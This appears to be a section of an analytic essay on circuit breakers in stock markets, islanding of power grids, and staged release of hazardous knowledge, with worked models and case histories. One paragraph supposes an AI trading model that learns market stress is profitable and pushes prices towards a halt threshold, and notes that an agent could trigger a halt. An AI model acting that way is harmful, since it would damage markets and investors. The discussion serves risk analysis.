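Their model has one share, which pays a single uncertain sum at the end of the day, and two groups of investors who disagree about how fast that sum will grow. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more of the share. Let S_P be what the share would cost if everyone were a pessimist and S_O what it would cost if everyone were an optimist. In the simplest case the disagreement about growth is a constant δ, and with time T − t left in the day

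S_O = S_P · e^(δ(T − t)).

Without a circuit breaker, the actual price S lies between the two and depends on who has the money. If the pessimists hold a fraction w of all wealth,

1/S = w/S_P + (1 − w)/S_O.

For example, if S_P is $98, S_O is $102 and the pessimists hold 20% of the wealth, the price is $101.17.

Now suppose a circuit breaker closes the market for the rest of the day. An optimist who still owes money might be ruined if the news got worse, because he could not sell, so the optimists repay their loans before the market closes. With no borrowers, the pessimists cannot lend and must also keep all their wealth in the share. They will do so only at $98, which is 3% lower than before, although only the ability to trade has changed.

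The optimists can foresee this, so they start selling shares to reduce their debts as the price nears the threshold, which moves the price towards $98 before the halt. A little bad news now lowers the price for two reasons, because the share is worth less and because a halt has become more likely. This makes prices more volatile and a halt more probable. The effect is negligible far from the threshold and also small very close to it, where the price would probably have crossed anyway.

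The effect is stronger when there are fewer pessimists. With half the wealth in pessimists' hands, the price before the halt would have been $99.96, and closing the market would have lowered it by 2% instead of 3%. The effect is also stronger early in the day, because a closure then lasts longer and the factor e^(δ(T − t)) is larger.

In the model, circuit breakers increase some measures of volatility and reduce others. A tight limit reduces the typical gap between the day's highest and lowest price and makes extremely large gaps rarer, because trading stops. But medium-sized gaps become more common, and prices move around more within them. Chen, Petukhov and Wang warn that an exchange will underestimate how often a new limit will trigger if it uses price data from before the limit, because traders behaved differently then. The exchange may therefore set the limit too tight.

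The 2017 draft emphasised the drawbacks of circuit breakers. In the published version, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) concluded that a circuit breaker can make investors better or worse off overall, depending on why they trade. Some people trade to share risk, as when a retiree sells shares to somebody better able to bear a loss, and a halt prevents these useful trades. Others speculate on mistaken beliefs, and a halt may keep them from harming themselves. The published paper also reports data supporting the predicted rise in volatility and trading near the threshold.

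Most real halts last 15 or 20 minutes, whereas the model's halt lasts until the end of the day. A short halt should therefore have a weaker magnet effect. The model applies better to the later thresholds that close the market for the day, especially when the first halt leaves prices just above one of them.

### China in 2016 and the United States in 2020

China's rule had this flaw, with only two percentage points between the thresholds for the first halt and the closure. On 4 January 2016, the first trading day under the rule, the CSI 300 fell by 5% and trading stopped for 15 minutes. Within seven minutes of trading resuming, the index was down 7% and the market closed. The same thing happened on 7 January, when the whole session, including the halt, lasted half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

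The two January crashes fit the magnet effect, but investors also had other reasons to sell that week. The yuan was weakening, and a six-month ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Shanghai shares also fell by 6.4% on 26 January, when no circuit breaker was in force. The rule probably made the two crashes faster, but two trading days are too few to show how much of the fall it caused.

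The American rule had its first real test since 1997 in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. The S&P 500 reached the 7% threshold on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, but never the second threshold at 13%. It closed down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2% on those days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm, and it recommended keeping the thresholds, though its members were to some extent judging their own rule. The four days also provide little evidence about the magnet effect, because on three of them the halt came within six minutes of the opening, and on 16 March almost immediately, which left traders hardly any time to anticipate it.

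### Korea in 2026

Korea has since tested its circuit breakers far more often than any of these earlier cases. They halted the KOSPI market six times between taking effect in December 1998 and the end of 2025. They halted it nine more times in the first seven months of 2026, according to Moon (2026), in *Sidecars as routine as meals*. Sidecars became even more common, rising from 3 on the KOSPI in 2025 to 43 in 2026 by 30 July, compared with 26 in 2008 during the global financial crisis. In July 2026, they occurred on 14 of the first 20 trading days. Of the 43, 20 paused program buying because futures had risen too fast.

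On 28 July a sidecar paused program selling soon after the opening, but the index kept falling. At 10:13 it was down 8.02%, and the exchange halted the whole market for 20 minutes. Later that day the loss exceeded 11%, and the index closed about 10.8% down. On 29 July a sidecar again failed to prevent a full halt, this time shortly after 12:30, but the index recovered some of its losses and closed 5.98% down. The KOSPI and the KOSDAQ, Korea's second market, had never before both halted on two consecutive days.

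Both markets halted again on 15 October. On 6 November the KOSPI opened 2.24% lower after a severe fall in American technology shares and reached the 8% limit three minutes later. Yoon (2026), in *US "AI shock" devastates Korean stocks*, counts this as the eleventh KOSPI halt of the year. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) calls it the tenth. The counts have differed since July, when English-language reports called the halt on the 29th the eighth of the year, although Korean reports had already counted eight by the 28th.

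Im (2026) reported in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* that the number of KOSPI sidecars had reached 49 by 23 September. There were at least five more by 24 November, the last two on consecutive days. On 23 November the exchange paused program selling with the index down 5.11% (The Korea Times, *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026). On 24 November it paused program buying after a sharp rise (The Korea Times, *KRX activates buy-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp rise*, 2026).

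Critics of the sidecar argue that orders pile up during the pause and arrive all at once afterwards. They say five minutes is too short to change anybody's opinion of the market, and that traders may rush to place orders before the pause begins (the magnet effect). They also object that the rule applies equally to a market that is breaking down and one that is adjusting to news, and that its current form dates from 2001, before high-frequency trading became common. Seo (2026), in *Frequent sidecars and restoring trust in the alarm bell*, adds that investors will stop paying attention to an alarm that sounds every other day.

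Shin Se-don, an emeritus professor of economics at Sookmyung Women's University, told Lee that the market had been overheated and that a correction was inevitable. This is a reasonable defence of the sidecar, which is meant to keep sudden moves in futures from spreading to shares, not to stop investors from selling shares they consider overpriced. A high number of activations shows mainly that prices moved a lot. To find out whether the sidecar reduces the spillover, researchers would have to compare similar moves just above and just below the 5% trigger, but the public argument has mostly relied on the totals.

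In July, the Korea Exchange rejected calls to abolish the rule but said it would improve it if necessary, according to Park (2026) in *"It rang 68 times this year alone"*. The trigger was unchanged on 24 November.

### What halts delay and what they prevent

If halts usually stopped a fall, the index would tend to close above the level where trading was halted. The American and Korean cases are mixed.

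| Market and date | Threshold | Change at the close |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, 9 March 2020 | −7% | −7.6% |
| S&P 500, 12 March 2020 | −7% | −9.5% |
| S&P 500, 16 March 2020 | −7% | −12.0% |
| S&P 500, 18 March 2020 | −7% | −5.2% |
| KOSPI, 28 July 2026 | −8% | −10.8% |
| KOSPI, 29 July 2026 | −8% | −6.0% |
| KOSDAQ, 15 October 2026 | −8% | −7.7% |

The market closed below the threshold on four of the seven days and above it on three. This is roughly the split to expect if halts had no effect on the direction of prices, although seven days are too few to rule out a modest benefit. (The closing figures for 28 July and 15 October are calculated from reported index levels.) The Korea Times' *KRX issues buy-side sidecar amid KOSDAQ's sharp increase* (2026) reports that the KOSDAQ then rose by more than 5% on 16 October. Part of the previous day's fall may therefore have been panic, but the halt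 did not prevent it.

A trading halt can prevent a loss or only delay it, depending on the cause. In May 2010 buyers were missing for a few seconds, and a pause was enough to bring them back. In Korea in 2026 much of the bad news came from abroad, including doubts about spending on AI and the fall in American technology shares, and investors still believed it twenty minutes later. By 6 November the companies on the KOSPI had lost 44% of their peak market value, or 3,275 trillion won, according to Financial News' *KOSPI crashes 11% in two days* (2026).

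Halts limit how much an index can fall in one day. If Korea's market closes for the day after a 20% fall, an index that starts at 100 ends the day at about 80 in the worst case, or slightly lower because the rule takes effect only after a minute. The next day's limit is measured from the new level, so the index could be at 64 after two such days and at 33 after five. The rule therefore slows a loss without limiting its total size. It also limits only recorded prices, and a share that nobody can sell may already be worth less than its last recorded price.

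Limits on borrowing address the cause more directly. In the earlier example, lowering L from 4 to 2.5 halves λ from 0.6 to 0.3, so a 2% fall grows to less than 3% instead of 5%. The limits apply before anything goes wrong and give traders no threshold to race towards. They also make halts more useful, because fewer funds have to sell when trading resumes. If confidence in halts encourages funds to borrow more, it raises λ and forces more funds to sell.

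A circuit breaker can also allow a small amount of selling to have a large effect. When an index is down 7.9%, a further fall of a tenth of a percentage point can stop all trading for twenty minutes, and the magnet effect may cause part of that fall. An AI agent with a modest budget could not move the KOSPI by 8%, but on a bad day it might be able to cause the last tenth of a point. Korea's one-minute requirement makes this more expensive, because the agent would have to keep the index below the limit for a full minute while other traders could buy. A price band on a single share is a less attractive target, since triggering it stops trading only in that share.

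Financial authorities had begun to consider AI traders before Korea's record year. In October 2024 the International Monetary Fund recommended that authorities and exchanges adjust circuit breakers, or design new ones, for flash crashes that AI-driven trading might cause. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that many firms might use similar models and therefore sell at the same moment, which corresponds to a larger q in the earlier example's λ. The committee also raised the possibility that a trading model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to bring it about. Such a model might deliberately push prices towards a circuit breaker's threshold. A halt would interrupt it for a few minutes, but it could trade in markets that stayed open, as Korean futures do during a sidecar, or resume when the halted market reopened.

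## Splitting power grids to contain failures

Power engineers can divide a grid into compartments, which is a stronger option than a trading halt. Mathematicians have proved which lines a failure can affect when a grid is divided in one particular way. Parts of the European grid broke away from the rest in 2006 and 2025, with very different results.

### How a lost line overloads others

A transmission grid consists of lines and *buses*, the points where lines, power stations and customers connect. Electricity spreads over every available path, and more of it takes the paths that conduct better. When a line fails, its power moves to the remaining paths almost at once. If line e carried P_e megawatts, the flow on another line u changes by

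ΔP_u = K_eu × P_e.

Engineers call K_eu the *line outage distribution factor*. It depends on the layout of the grid and the properties of the lines, but not on how much power they carry. If line e was carrying 300 MW when it failed and K_eu is 0.4, line u then carries an extra 120 MW. If the total load on u exceeds its limit, a protective relay disconnects it, and its power shifts to other lines.

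After one power line fails, the next to fail may be far away. In the 1996 blackout in the western United States, successive failures happened hundreds of kilometres apart (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2020, *Line Failure Localization of Power Networks Part I*). Disconnecting the area around the first fault may therefore miss the lines most at risk.

### Islanding step by step

Islanding means deliberately splitting a grid into parts that run separately. It is a last resort when ordinary measures cannot stop a cascade of failures, and it is possible because operators can open and close most lines remotely.

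Somebody, or more likely an automatic system, first has to detect that the grid's generators are falling out of step. All the generators on an alternating-current grid normally turn in step, at 50 cycles per second (50 hertz) in Europe. After a severe fault, groups of generators can start to speed up and slow down relative to each other. If they drift too far out of step, they lose *synchronism*, and the forces between them can damage equipment.

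The next step is to choose which lines to open. Generators that swing together should stay in the same island, since an island could collapse if it contains generators that are already falling out of step with each other. The boundary should also cross lines that carry little power, because the power they carried becomes a surplus on one side and a shortage on the other.

Each island then has to balance its own supply and demand. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls at a rate of roughly

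50 × (shortage ÷ generating capacity) ÷ 2H hertz per second,

where H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could replace their full output. With a shortage of 5% and an H of 5 seconds, the frequency falls by a quarter of a hertz per second and reaches 49 Hz in four seconds.

That is too fast for people to react, so relays disconnect customers automatically, which engineers call *load shedding*. Under the European rules in force in 2006, the pumps that refill storage reservoirs switched off at 49.5 Hz, and customers lost power in steps from about 49 Hz. Power stations on the main grid were supposed to stay connected down to 47.5 Hz, so load shedding had to stop the fall before the frequency got that low. An island that generates more power than it uses must reduce generation instead.

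To reconnect two islands, operators bring them to nearly the same frequency and phase before closing a line between them.

Researchers have written a great deal about islanding, but grid operators have made limited use of it, according to Lan and Zocca (2021) in *Mixed-integer linear programming approaches for tree partitioning of power networks*.

### Choosing the lines to open

Suppose an operator wants k islands and has identified k groups of generators that swing together. Let f_ij be the power on the line between buses i and j. A standard version of the problem is to

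minimise Σ |f_ij| over all lines between different islands,

subject to three conditions:

- every bus belongs to exactly one island;
- each island is connected;
- each group of generators lies inside its own island.

Other versions minimise the gap between supply and demand in each island.

*Tree partitioning* is a milder alternative that leaves some of the lines between the parts in service. The parts, called regions, stay connected, but without any loop running through several of them. Three regions in a row with one line between neighbours would qualify. With k regions, exactly k − 1 connecting lines remain. Each is a *bridge*, a line whose loss would split the grid in two. If R is the set of lines to switch off, the problem becomes

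minimise r(R),

subject to the grid staying connected, the regions forming a tree and each group of generators staying together. The cost r(R) can be the total power on the lines in R, as before. It can also be the highest value of |f_ij|/c_ij on any line left in service, where c_ij is that line's capacity, so a value above 1 means an overload.

Lan and Zocca wrote both versions in a form that standard software can solve exactly. They tested ten networks, each with two to five regions. When the aim was to switch off as little power as possible, the software found a provably best solution within ten minutes in 38 of 40 cases. A faster method, which chooses the regions first and then the lines, took at most 31 seconds but found the best solution in only 22 cases. On a French network with 2,848 buses, the exact method took about four seconds for two regions and nearly three minutes for three.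 Cascades can end in less than half a minute, so operators would probably have to prepare most of these plans in advance.

These proofs of optimality show only that no other choice of lines has a lower r. An island could still fail from voltage or frequency instability, which the equations leave out.

### The tree-partition theorem

*Failure Localization in Power Systems via Tree Partitions* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2018) contains a different proof, about how far a failure can reach. Removing every bridge from a map of the grid leaves connected pieces called *regions*. Some regions contain a *cut vertex*, a bus that is the only connection between two parts of the region. Splitting a region at every cut vertex divides it into *cells*. A computer can find all the regions and cells quickly, even for a very large grid.

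The proof starts from an exact formula for K_eu. Let line e connect buses i and j, and let line u connect buses w and z. Each line has a *susceptance* B, which measures how readily it carries power. A tree is a set of lines that connects buses without forming a loop, and its weight is the product of its lines' susceptances. If e is not a bridge, then

K_eu = B_u × [T(iw, jz) − T(iz, jw)] / T₋ₑ.

T(iw, jz) is the total weight of all the ways to cover the grid with two separate trees, one containing i and w and the other containing j and z. T(iz, jw) is the same with w and z exchanged. T₋ₑ is the total weight of all trees that connect the whole grid without using e.

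For e to affect u, there must therefore be two separate trees that each reach from one line to the other. If the lines are in different cells, both trees would have to pass through the same bus, which separate trees cannot do. Both terms in the bracket are then zero, and so is K_eu.

The full theorem covers a grid under normal conditions, which means that every bridge carries some power and that every cell can help to correct an imbalance. (More exactly, each cell must contain a bus that adjusts its supply or demand and is not a cut vertex.) The susceptances must also include small random variations, as real ones do. Then, with probability one, the loss of line e changes the flow on line u if and only if

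1. e and u belong to the same cell, or
2. e is a bridge.

In a perfectly symmetrical network, two effects inside a cell can cancel exactly. The random variations rule this out, because the slightest irregularity prevents it. The protective half of the theorem, that losing a line other than a bridge changes nothing outside its cell, requires only the simplified model of power flow, not the random variations or the normal conditions.

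A grid of six buses is enough to show this. Buses 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, buses 4, 5 and 6 form another, and a bridge connects 3 to 4. Bus 1 generates 150 MW and bus 2 uses 90 MW. Bus 5 generates 30 MW and bus 6 uses 90 MW. Because all lines have the same susceptance, two thirds of the power sent from one corner of a triangle to another flows along the direct line and one third flows through the third corner. This gives the flows in the first column.

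| Line | Before (MW) | After losing line 1–2 | After losing the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 80 | lost | 60 |
| 1–3 | 70 | 150 | 30 |
| 3–2 | 10 | 90 | 30 |
| 3–4 (bridge) | 60 | 60 | lost |
| 4–5 | 10 | 10 | 10, reversed |
| 4–6 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| 5–6 | 40 | 40 | 20 |

Losing line 1–2 pushes 80 MW onto each of the other two lines in its triangle and changes nothing elsewhere. Losing the bridge changes the flow on every remaining line. The first triangle then has 60 MW too much, so bus 1 reduces its output to 90 MW. The second is 60 MW short and, if bus 5 cannot generate more, customers at bus 6 lose two thirds of their supply. If a third triangle shared only bus 6 with the second, those two triangles would be in the same region but in different cells, and losing a line in one would not change the flows in the other.

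### What the theorem bounds

Under the theorem, power flow outside the cell does not change at all, however much power the lost line carried. Guo and colleagues extended this in 2020 to several lines failing at once, provided the grid stays connected. Few world-side measures have such a clear guarantee. But the guarantee covers only one step of a cascade, and it does not limit how many people lose power.

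Suppose line 1–3 in the same small grid has a limit of 100 MW. After the loss of line 1–2 it carries 150 MW, so a relay disconnects it. Line 1–3 had become a bridge because it was the only remaining connection to bus 1. Its loss cuts off the generator and leaves the two triangles with a total of 30 MW to meet 180 MW of demand. The effects of the first failure did not cross the bridge between the triangles, but the second failure spreads a shortage across it. Guo and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that a full account of cascades would have to include line capacities.

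Complete islanding gives a different bound. As long as every connection between islands stays open, no failure inside an island can disconnect more than that island's own demand, which is M in the earlier notation. But opening the bridge in the example immediately cuts off 60 MW of demand, even if nothing else fails.

An operator might combine the two methods by creating bridges first and opening them only if a region starts to collapse. The other regions would then lose only their imports from the failing region, provided they withstood the shock. This works best when the bridges carry little power. If a region balances its own supply and demand, its bridge carries no power and losing it doesn't affect flows.

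An attacker who knows the layout would target a heavily loaded bridge. Tree partitioning lowers the amplification of most line failures but leaves a few lines whose loss affects the whole grid, and the worst leverage point determines G.

### A simplified model and real lines

The theorem relies on what engineers call the DC power flow model. Despite its name, it describes alternating-current grids. It ignores losses, treats voltages as fixed and makes the flow on each line proportional to the difference in phase between its ends:

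f_ij = b_ij(θ_i − θ_j),

where b_ij is the susceptance and θ the phase angle. For the full equations, in which voltages vary, Lan and Zocca know of no formal proof. They cite simulations in which tree partitions contained the great majority of line failures. That is good evidence that the method usually works, but it is not a guarantee.

Most grids also have too many loops for the theorem to help much without changes. In *Refining bridge-block decompositions through two-stage and recursive tree partitioning* (2021), Lan and Zocca describe a standard test network in which 71 of the 73 buses belong to one region. Operators have to switch off working lines to create smaller regions. In *A Spectral Representation of Power Systems* (2021), Zocca, Liang and colleagues conclude that less redundancy often makes a grid more robust against spreading line failures.

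Splitting a grid can add little load to the remaining lines. Guo and colleagues divided a 118-bus test network into two regions of similar size by switching off three lines. About 47% of the remaining lines then carried more power, but nine in ten of these increases were 10% or less. Switching off a line can also reduce total flow if it stops power from circulating around a loop.

Larger or finer divisions are harder to make without overloading lines. When Lan and Zocca looked for the division with the lowest peak load, they avoided overloads in 26 of 40 cases. In the other 14, the best division they found overloaded at least one line, by up to 58%. In their simulated cascades, tree partitioning substantially reduced the average loss of supply, but the comparison left out three networks. Two were French networks that lost less than 1% of supply before partitioning. The third was the 118-bus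 network, where the generators could not meet demand within the line limits once it was split into four regions.

Bridges can also conflict with the *N−1 criterion*, the basic rule that losing any single component must not start a cascade or cut off a significant amount of demand. A bridge that carries a lot of power may break this rule unless both sides can rebalance immediately if it fails.

### The European split of November 2006

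On the evening of 4 November 2006, a breach of the N−1 criterion split the European grid into three parts. The German operator E.ON Netz had agreed to switch off a double line over the river Ems so that the cruise ship *Norwegian Pearl* could pass underneath. The shipyard asked to move the passage three hours earlier, and E.ON Netz told its neighbours about the new time only that evening. The *Final Report* by UCTE, then the association of European grid operators, found that E.ON Netz staff judged from experience that the grid would still be secure without the line and did not run the required calculation.

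Another line, between E.ON Netz and its neighbour RWE, then came close to its limit. Relays were set to disconnect it at 3,000 amperes at one end and 2,100 at the other, but E.ON Netz's operators did not know about the lower setting. At 22:10 they connected two parts of a substation, expecting this to reduce the current on the line by 80 amperes. Instead, the current rose by 67 amperes, and the line disconnected two seconds later. Within another 15 seconds, cascading disconnections had split the continent's grid into western, north-eastern and south-eastern parts.

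The grid split along lines nobody had chosen, and the western area, from Portugal to parts of Germany and Croatia, lost about 9,000 MW of imports from the east. Its frequency fell to about 49 Hz in eight seconds. Load shedding disconnected about 17,000 MW of demand, roughly 9% of the area's total, and more than 15 million households lost power. Only about half of the load shedding was due to the lost imports. The rest was necessary because generators producing 10,900 MW had also disconnected. Many of them were wind turbines and small plants that switched off at 49.5 Hz, before load shedding for customers began. The north-east had a surplus of power, and its frequency rose to about 51.4 Hz.

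UCTE credited the automatic measures in each area and the operators' later actions with preventing a blackout across Europe. The fast separation probably also saved equipment from damage. After several failed attempts, the operators rejoined the three areas 38 minutes after the split, and supply was back to normal everywhere in less than two hours. Most of the roughly 450 million people served by the system never lost power. Load shedding worked, but the event is weaker evidence for splitting grids, because the split itself caused the shortage in the west.

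### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Load shedding failed completely in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from UCTE's successor ENTSO-E, identifies this as the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage.

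Generators and other equipment control voltage by supplying or absorbing *reactive power*, energy that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage, and many Spanish generators were absorbing it. Each generator that disconnected because of high voltage stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected, which means λ in the branching model was above 1.

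At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected 355 MW of generation. Nineteen seconds later the grid lost 727 MW near Badajoz, then another 928 MW across several provinces in the next two seconds. The frequency fell, and at 12:33:19 the Iberian Peninsula began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe.

Several automatic defences then acted. Load shedding disconnected pumps and customers in both countries. The link to Morocco opened because of low frequency, and at 12:33:21 relays opened the alternating-current lines to France because the two sides were out of step. ENTSO-E's panel found that the defence plans had worked as designed. However, they were designed for a shortage of generation, when removing demand helps. Disconnecting customers also leaves lines more lightly loaded, which raises the voltage, so load shedding may have made matters worse in this case. Modern Power Systems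 reported that the Spanish government's investigation raised this possibility. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, said load shedding on its own network had worked correctly but that it lacked the information to judge the local networks.

A larger reserve of voltage control could have prevented the cascade. More spinning machinery, which slows changes in frequency, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe, according to the panel's simulations. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, but some generators were required to stay connected only up to that level, and some disconnected before the voltage reached it. The distance d to the threshold was therefore close to zero at times, so a small disturbance could be enough. Operators also had to manually connect the devices that absorb reactive power, and at 12:32 only about 58%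 of that capacity was in use. The panel recommended a limit of 420 kilovolts, automatic switching of these devices, and defence plans that respond to voltage.

The tree-partition theorem could not have given any assurance here, because it treats voltage as fixed.

ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) reports that, outside the peninsula, the blackout briefly affected a small area of south-western France and the rest of the European grid had no significant disturbance. It does not attribute this to the separation, but a working compartment wall would produce the same result. Once the lines to France had disconnected, the collapsing grid could no longer draw power from France or disturb its frequency. The peninsula lost all its power. The outcome fits the bound I ≤ M, where M was the electricity supply of two countries.

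### The best size for a grid

Dividing Iberia into smaller permanent grids would reduce M, but each grid would get less help from its neighbours. UCTE described mutual assistance as the original purpose of connecting Europe's national grids. The benefit is partly statistical. If n similar regions have independent shortages, their combined shortage varies only √n times as much as one region's. Four connected regions therefore need about two units of reserve, instead of the four they would need if separate. The saving is smaller when a cold spell affects all of them at once.

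Bruce Carreras, David Newman and Ian Dobson simulated transmission grids of different sizes in *Does size matter?* (2014). They found that there appears to be an optimal size, which balances the benefits of a larger grid against the risk of large blackouts.

A simple calculation, which is not theirs, shows how such an optimum can arise. Suppose a region pays $16 million a year for reserves on its own and $16 million/√n when it shares them among n regions. Suppose also that each region starts one cascade from time to time, that it spreads to all n, and that this costs every region an average of $1 million a year. The yearly cost per region in millions is then

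16/√n + n.

This average is 17 for an isolated region, 12 for a grid of four regions and 20 for a grid of sixteen, so four is the best size. If better protection made cascades eight times rarer, the best size would rise to sixteen. Preventing cascades can therefore justify a larger grid, even though its worst blackout would also be larger. Anyone who mainly wants to limit the worst case, rather than the average, would choose a smaller grid.

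Isolated grids can be harder to restart, as the 2025 recovery showed. Attempts to restart the grid from local power stations failed in Galicia, Andalusia and several other regions, which had to wait for power from neighbouring areas. France and Morocco supplied power for the restart, and Portugal rejoined the European grid through Spain at 18:36. However, Damian Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, told Reuters that twice the connection capacity would neither have stopped the blackout nor sped up the recovery, as The Sun reported.

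Direct-current links offer a compromise because they carry power between grids that don't share a frequency. In 2006 the link between Italy and Greece kept operating while the areas at its two ends ran separately. Such links still need suitable controls. In 2025 the direct-current link between Spain and France kept transferring a fixed amount of power as the Iberian grid collapsed, and it disconnected three seconds after the other connections.

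## Staged access to hazardous knowledge

A grid operator can contain a failing region by opening the lines that connect it to the rest of the grid. Knowledge is much harder to contain because files are easy to copy, and nobody can find and delete every copy of a method that has reached the internet. A researcher therefore cannot take back a published paper, whereas an operator who opens the wrong line can usually close it again within the hour.

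Publishing a weakness also raises amplification, because readers don't have to pay to find it. Suppose a weakness costs $1 million to find and $100 to use, and using it causes $10 million of damage. An attacker who finds it causes about $10 of damage per dollar spent, while one who reads about it causes $100,000.

Knowledge can become more dangerous after its release. Researchers worked out the genetic sequence of poliovirus in 1981, when few people could have done any harm with it. In 2002, a group at Stony Brook built a working poliovirus from sequence data and DNA made to order, without any live virus to start from. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes this as the event that changed the policy debate. To judge the risk correctly in 1981, someone would have had to foresee two decades of progress in making DNA.

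*Staged access* means releasing hazardous knowledge or tools first to vetted people, and more widely later or never.

### The stages of control

Control can begin with limiting who sees a finding or uses a tool. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected defenders early access to a model that was good at hacking. In April 2026, OpenAI likewise offered its life-science model GPT-Rosalind only to qualified customers, through a "trusted access program". Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello had proposed a general framework for such programmes that January, in a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit. According to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), the framework's main principle is that access to a biological AI tool should depend on how risky the tool is.

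These programmes work only while the developer controls the model, so they cannot cover open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Each programme also covers a small part of the field. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* lists 1,196 models released since September 2024.

A discoverer can also delay publication until a fix exists. This is long-standing practice in computer security, where researchers usually tell the maker of a faulty program first and publish once the maker has had time to repair it.

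Some information never needs to be fully public. A researcher can publish the conclusion and share the hazardous data only with people who have a good reason to see it. Epoch AI, for example, lets anyone download its database but withholds the information on each model's safeguards, which researchers with a legitimate interest can request.

When hazardous knowledge is already public, the remaining option is to control the materials needed to use it. The knowledge is of little use without those materials, which have sellers, prices and delivery addresses. For many pathogens and toxins, one such material is synthetic DNA.

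### What delay buys

Delay helps only if the fix arrives before somebody else makes the same discovery. Suppose other people make it at an average rate of r times a year, and a fix takes T years. Divide the T years into n short intervals. The chance that nobody rediscovers the weakness in any one interval is about 1 − rT/n, so the chance that nobody does so in all of them is (1 − rT/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter this approaches

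e^(−rT),

which is the chance that the fix comes first.

| Time to fix | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 2 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 98% | 88% | 61% | 37% |
| 1 year | 90% | 61% | 14% | 2% |
| 4 years | 67% | 14% | 0.03% | under 0.001% |

Only the product rT matters, so halving the time to fix helps as much as halving the rate of rediscovery. Strictly, r should count only people who would misuse the finding or publish it, since a second discoverer who quietly reports it does no harm. If there is also a probability p that somebody hostile knew all along, the chance of fixing the problem in time falls to (1 − p)e^(−rT). With p at 20%, r at 0.5 per year and a fix that takes a year, that chance is 49% instead of 61%.

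Some hazardous knowledge has no fix. No update can protect people from a pathogen the way a software patch protects a computer, so T is effectively infinite and the chance of a fix arriving in time is zero. In such cases, delay gives people an average of 1/r years to develop vaccines and prepare hospitals.

### How AI changes the rate

If n groups could each make the discovery at a rate ρ, then r = n × ρ. AI can raise both factors by making more groups capable and helping each one search faster. Doubling both raises r from 0.5 to 2 and lowers the chance that a one-year fix comes before the discovery from 61% to 14%.

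AI can also shorten T. If it speeds up repairs as much as discoveries, rT stays the same and the situation is no worse. That seems plausible for a fault in a single program, but much less so when the fix means replacing equipment in thousands of organisations, because most of the time goes on budgeting, testing and installation.

The formula also assumes that rediscoveries happen at random, which may be wrong for AI. Companies train their models in similar ways, so several models may become capable of the same discovery within a few weeks. In the extreme case, where a rival always makes the discovery exactly 90 days later, a fix that takes 80 days would always be in time and one that takes 100 days would always be late. With r = 4, an average wait of about 90 days, the formula gives these fixes roughly a 42% and a 33% chance of being in time. If rivals follow after a fixed delay, the formula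 therefore overstates the defender's chances for repairs that take longer than that delay.

### The cryptography disclosures of 2026

In late 2026 AI companies had to apply staged access to discoveries about the encryption that protects the internet. At least three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google, had told the US government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. They had been talking privately since the summer with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The companies had not broken the encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

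The government then asked them to pause this research. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that all three had paused it, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a report carried by Geo News. One of the sources said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had mostly stopped in November. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results.

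In the first official announcement, on 2 December, the NSA and two other American cybersecurity offices said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that there was no immediate and widespread threat. They did not name the systems. The NSA urged the owners of classified and military networks to speed up their move to *post-quantum cryptography*, newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers. It also listed older methods to remove and suggested larger versions of established methods as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet switch (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

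In the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always existed, but they do not affect the American post-quantum standards. The companies had reported them promptly and consulted the government on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

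Anthropic took another set of cryptographic results through every stage of release, instead of stopping at the first as it did with the other finding. On 30 November it published research on a possible quantum attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards. It first showed the results to the government and a panel of outside cryptographers, then released them in full because they posed no practical threat to current systems.

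The joint statement gives a rare real-world example of near-simultaneous discovery. Outsiders can't calculate r from it because it omits whether the two companies found the same weaknesses and how far apart in time they found them. But a very low r is hard to believe when two teams reached results of this kind "in recent months".

T is better known, and it is long. A presidential order of June 2026 gave federal agencies until 2035 to complete the move, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. Even at an r of 0.5, a half-year migration has a 78% chance of finishing in time, compared with 14% for a four-year migration. Migration does not protect messages already intercepted, and the NSA warned that adversaries are storing encrypted data now to read later.

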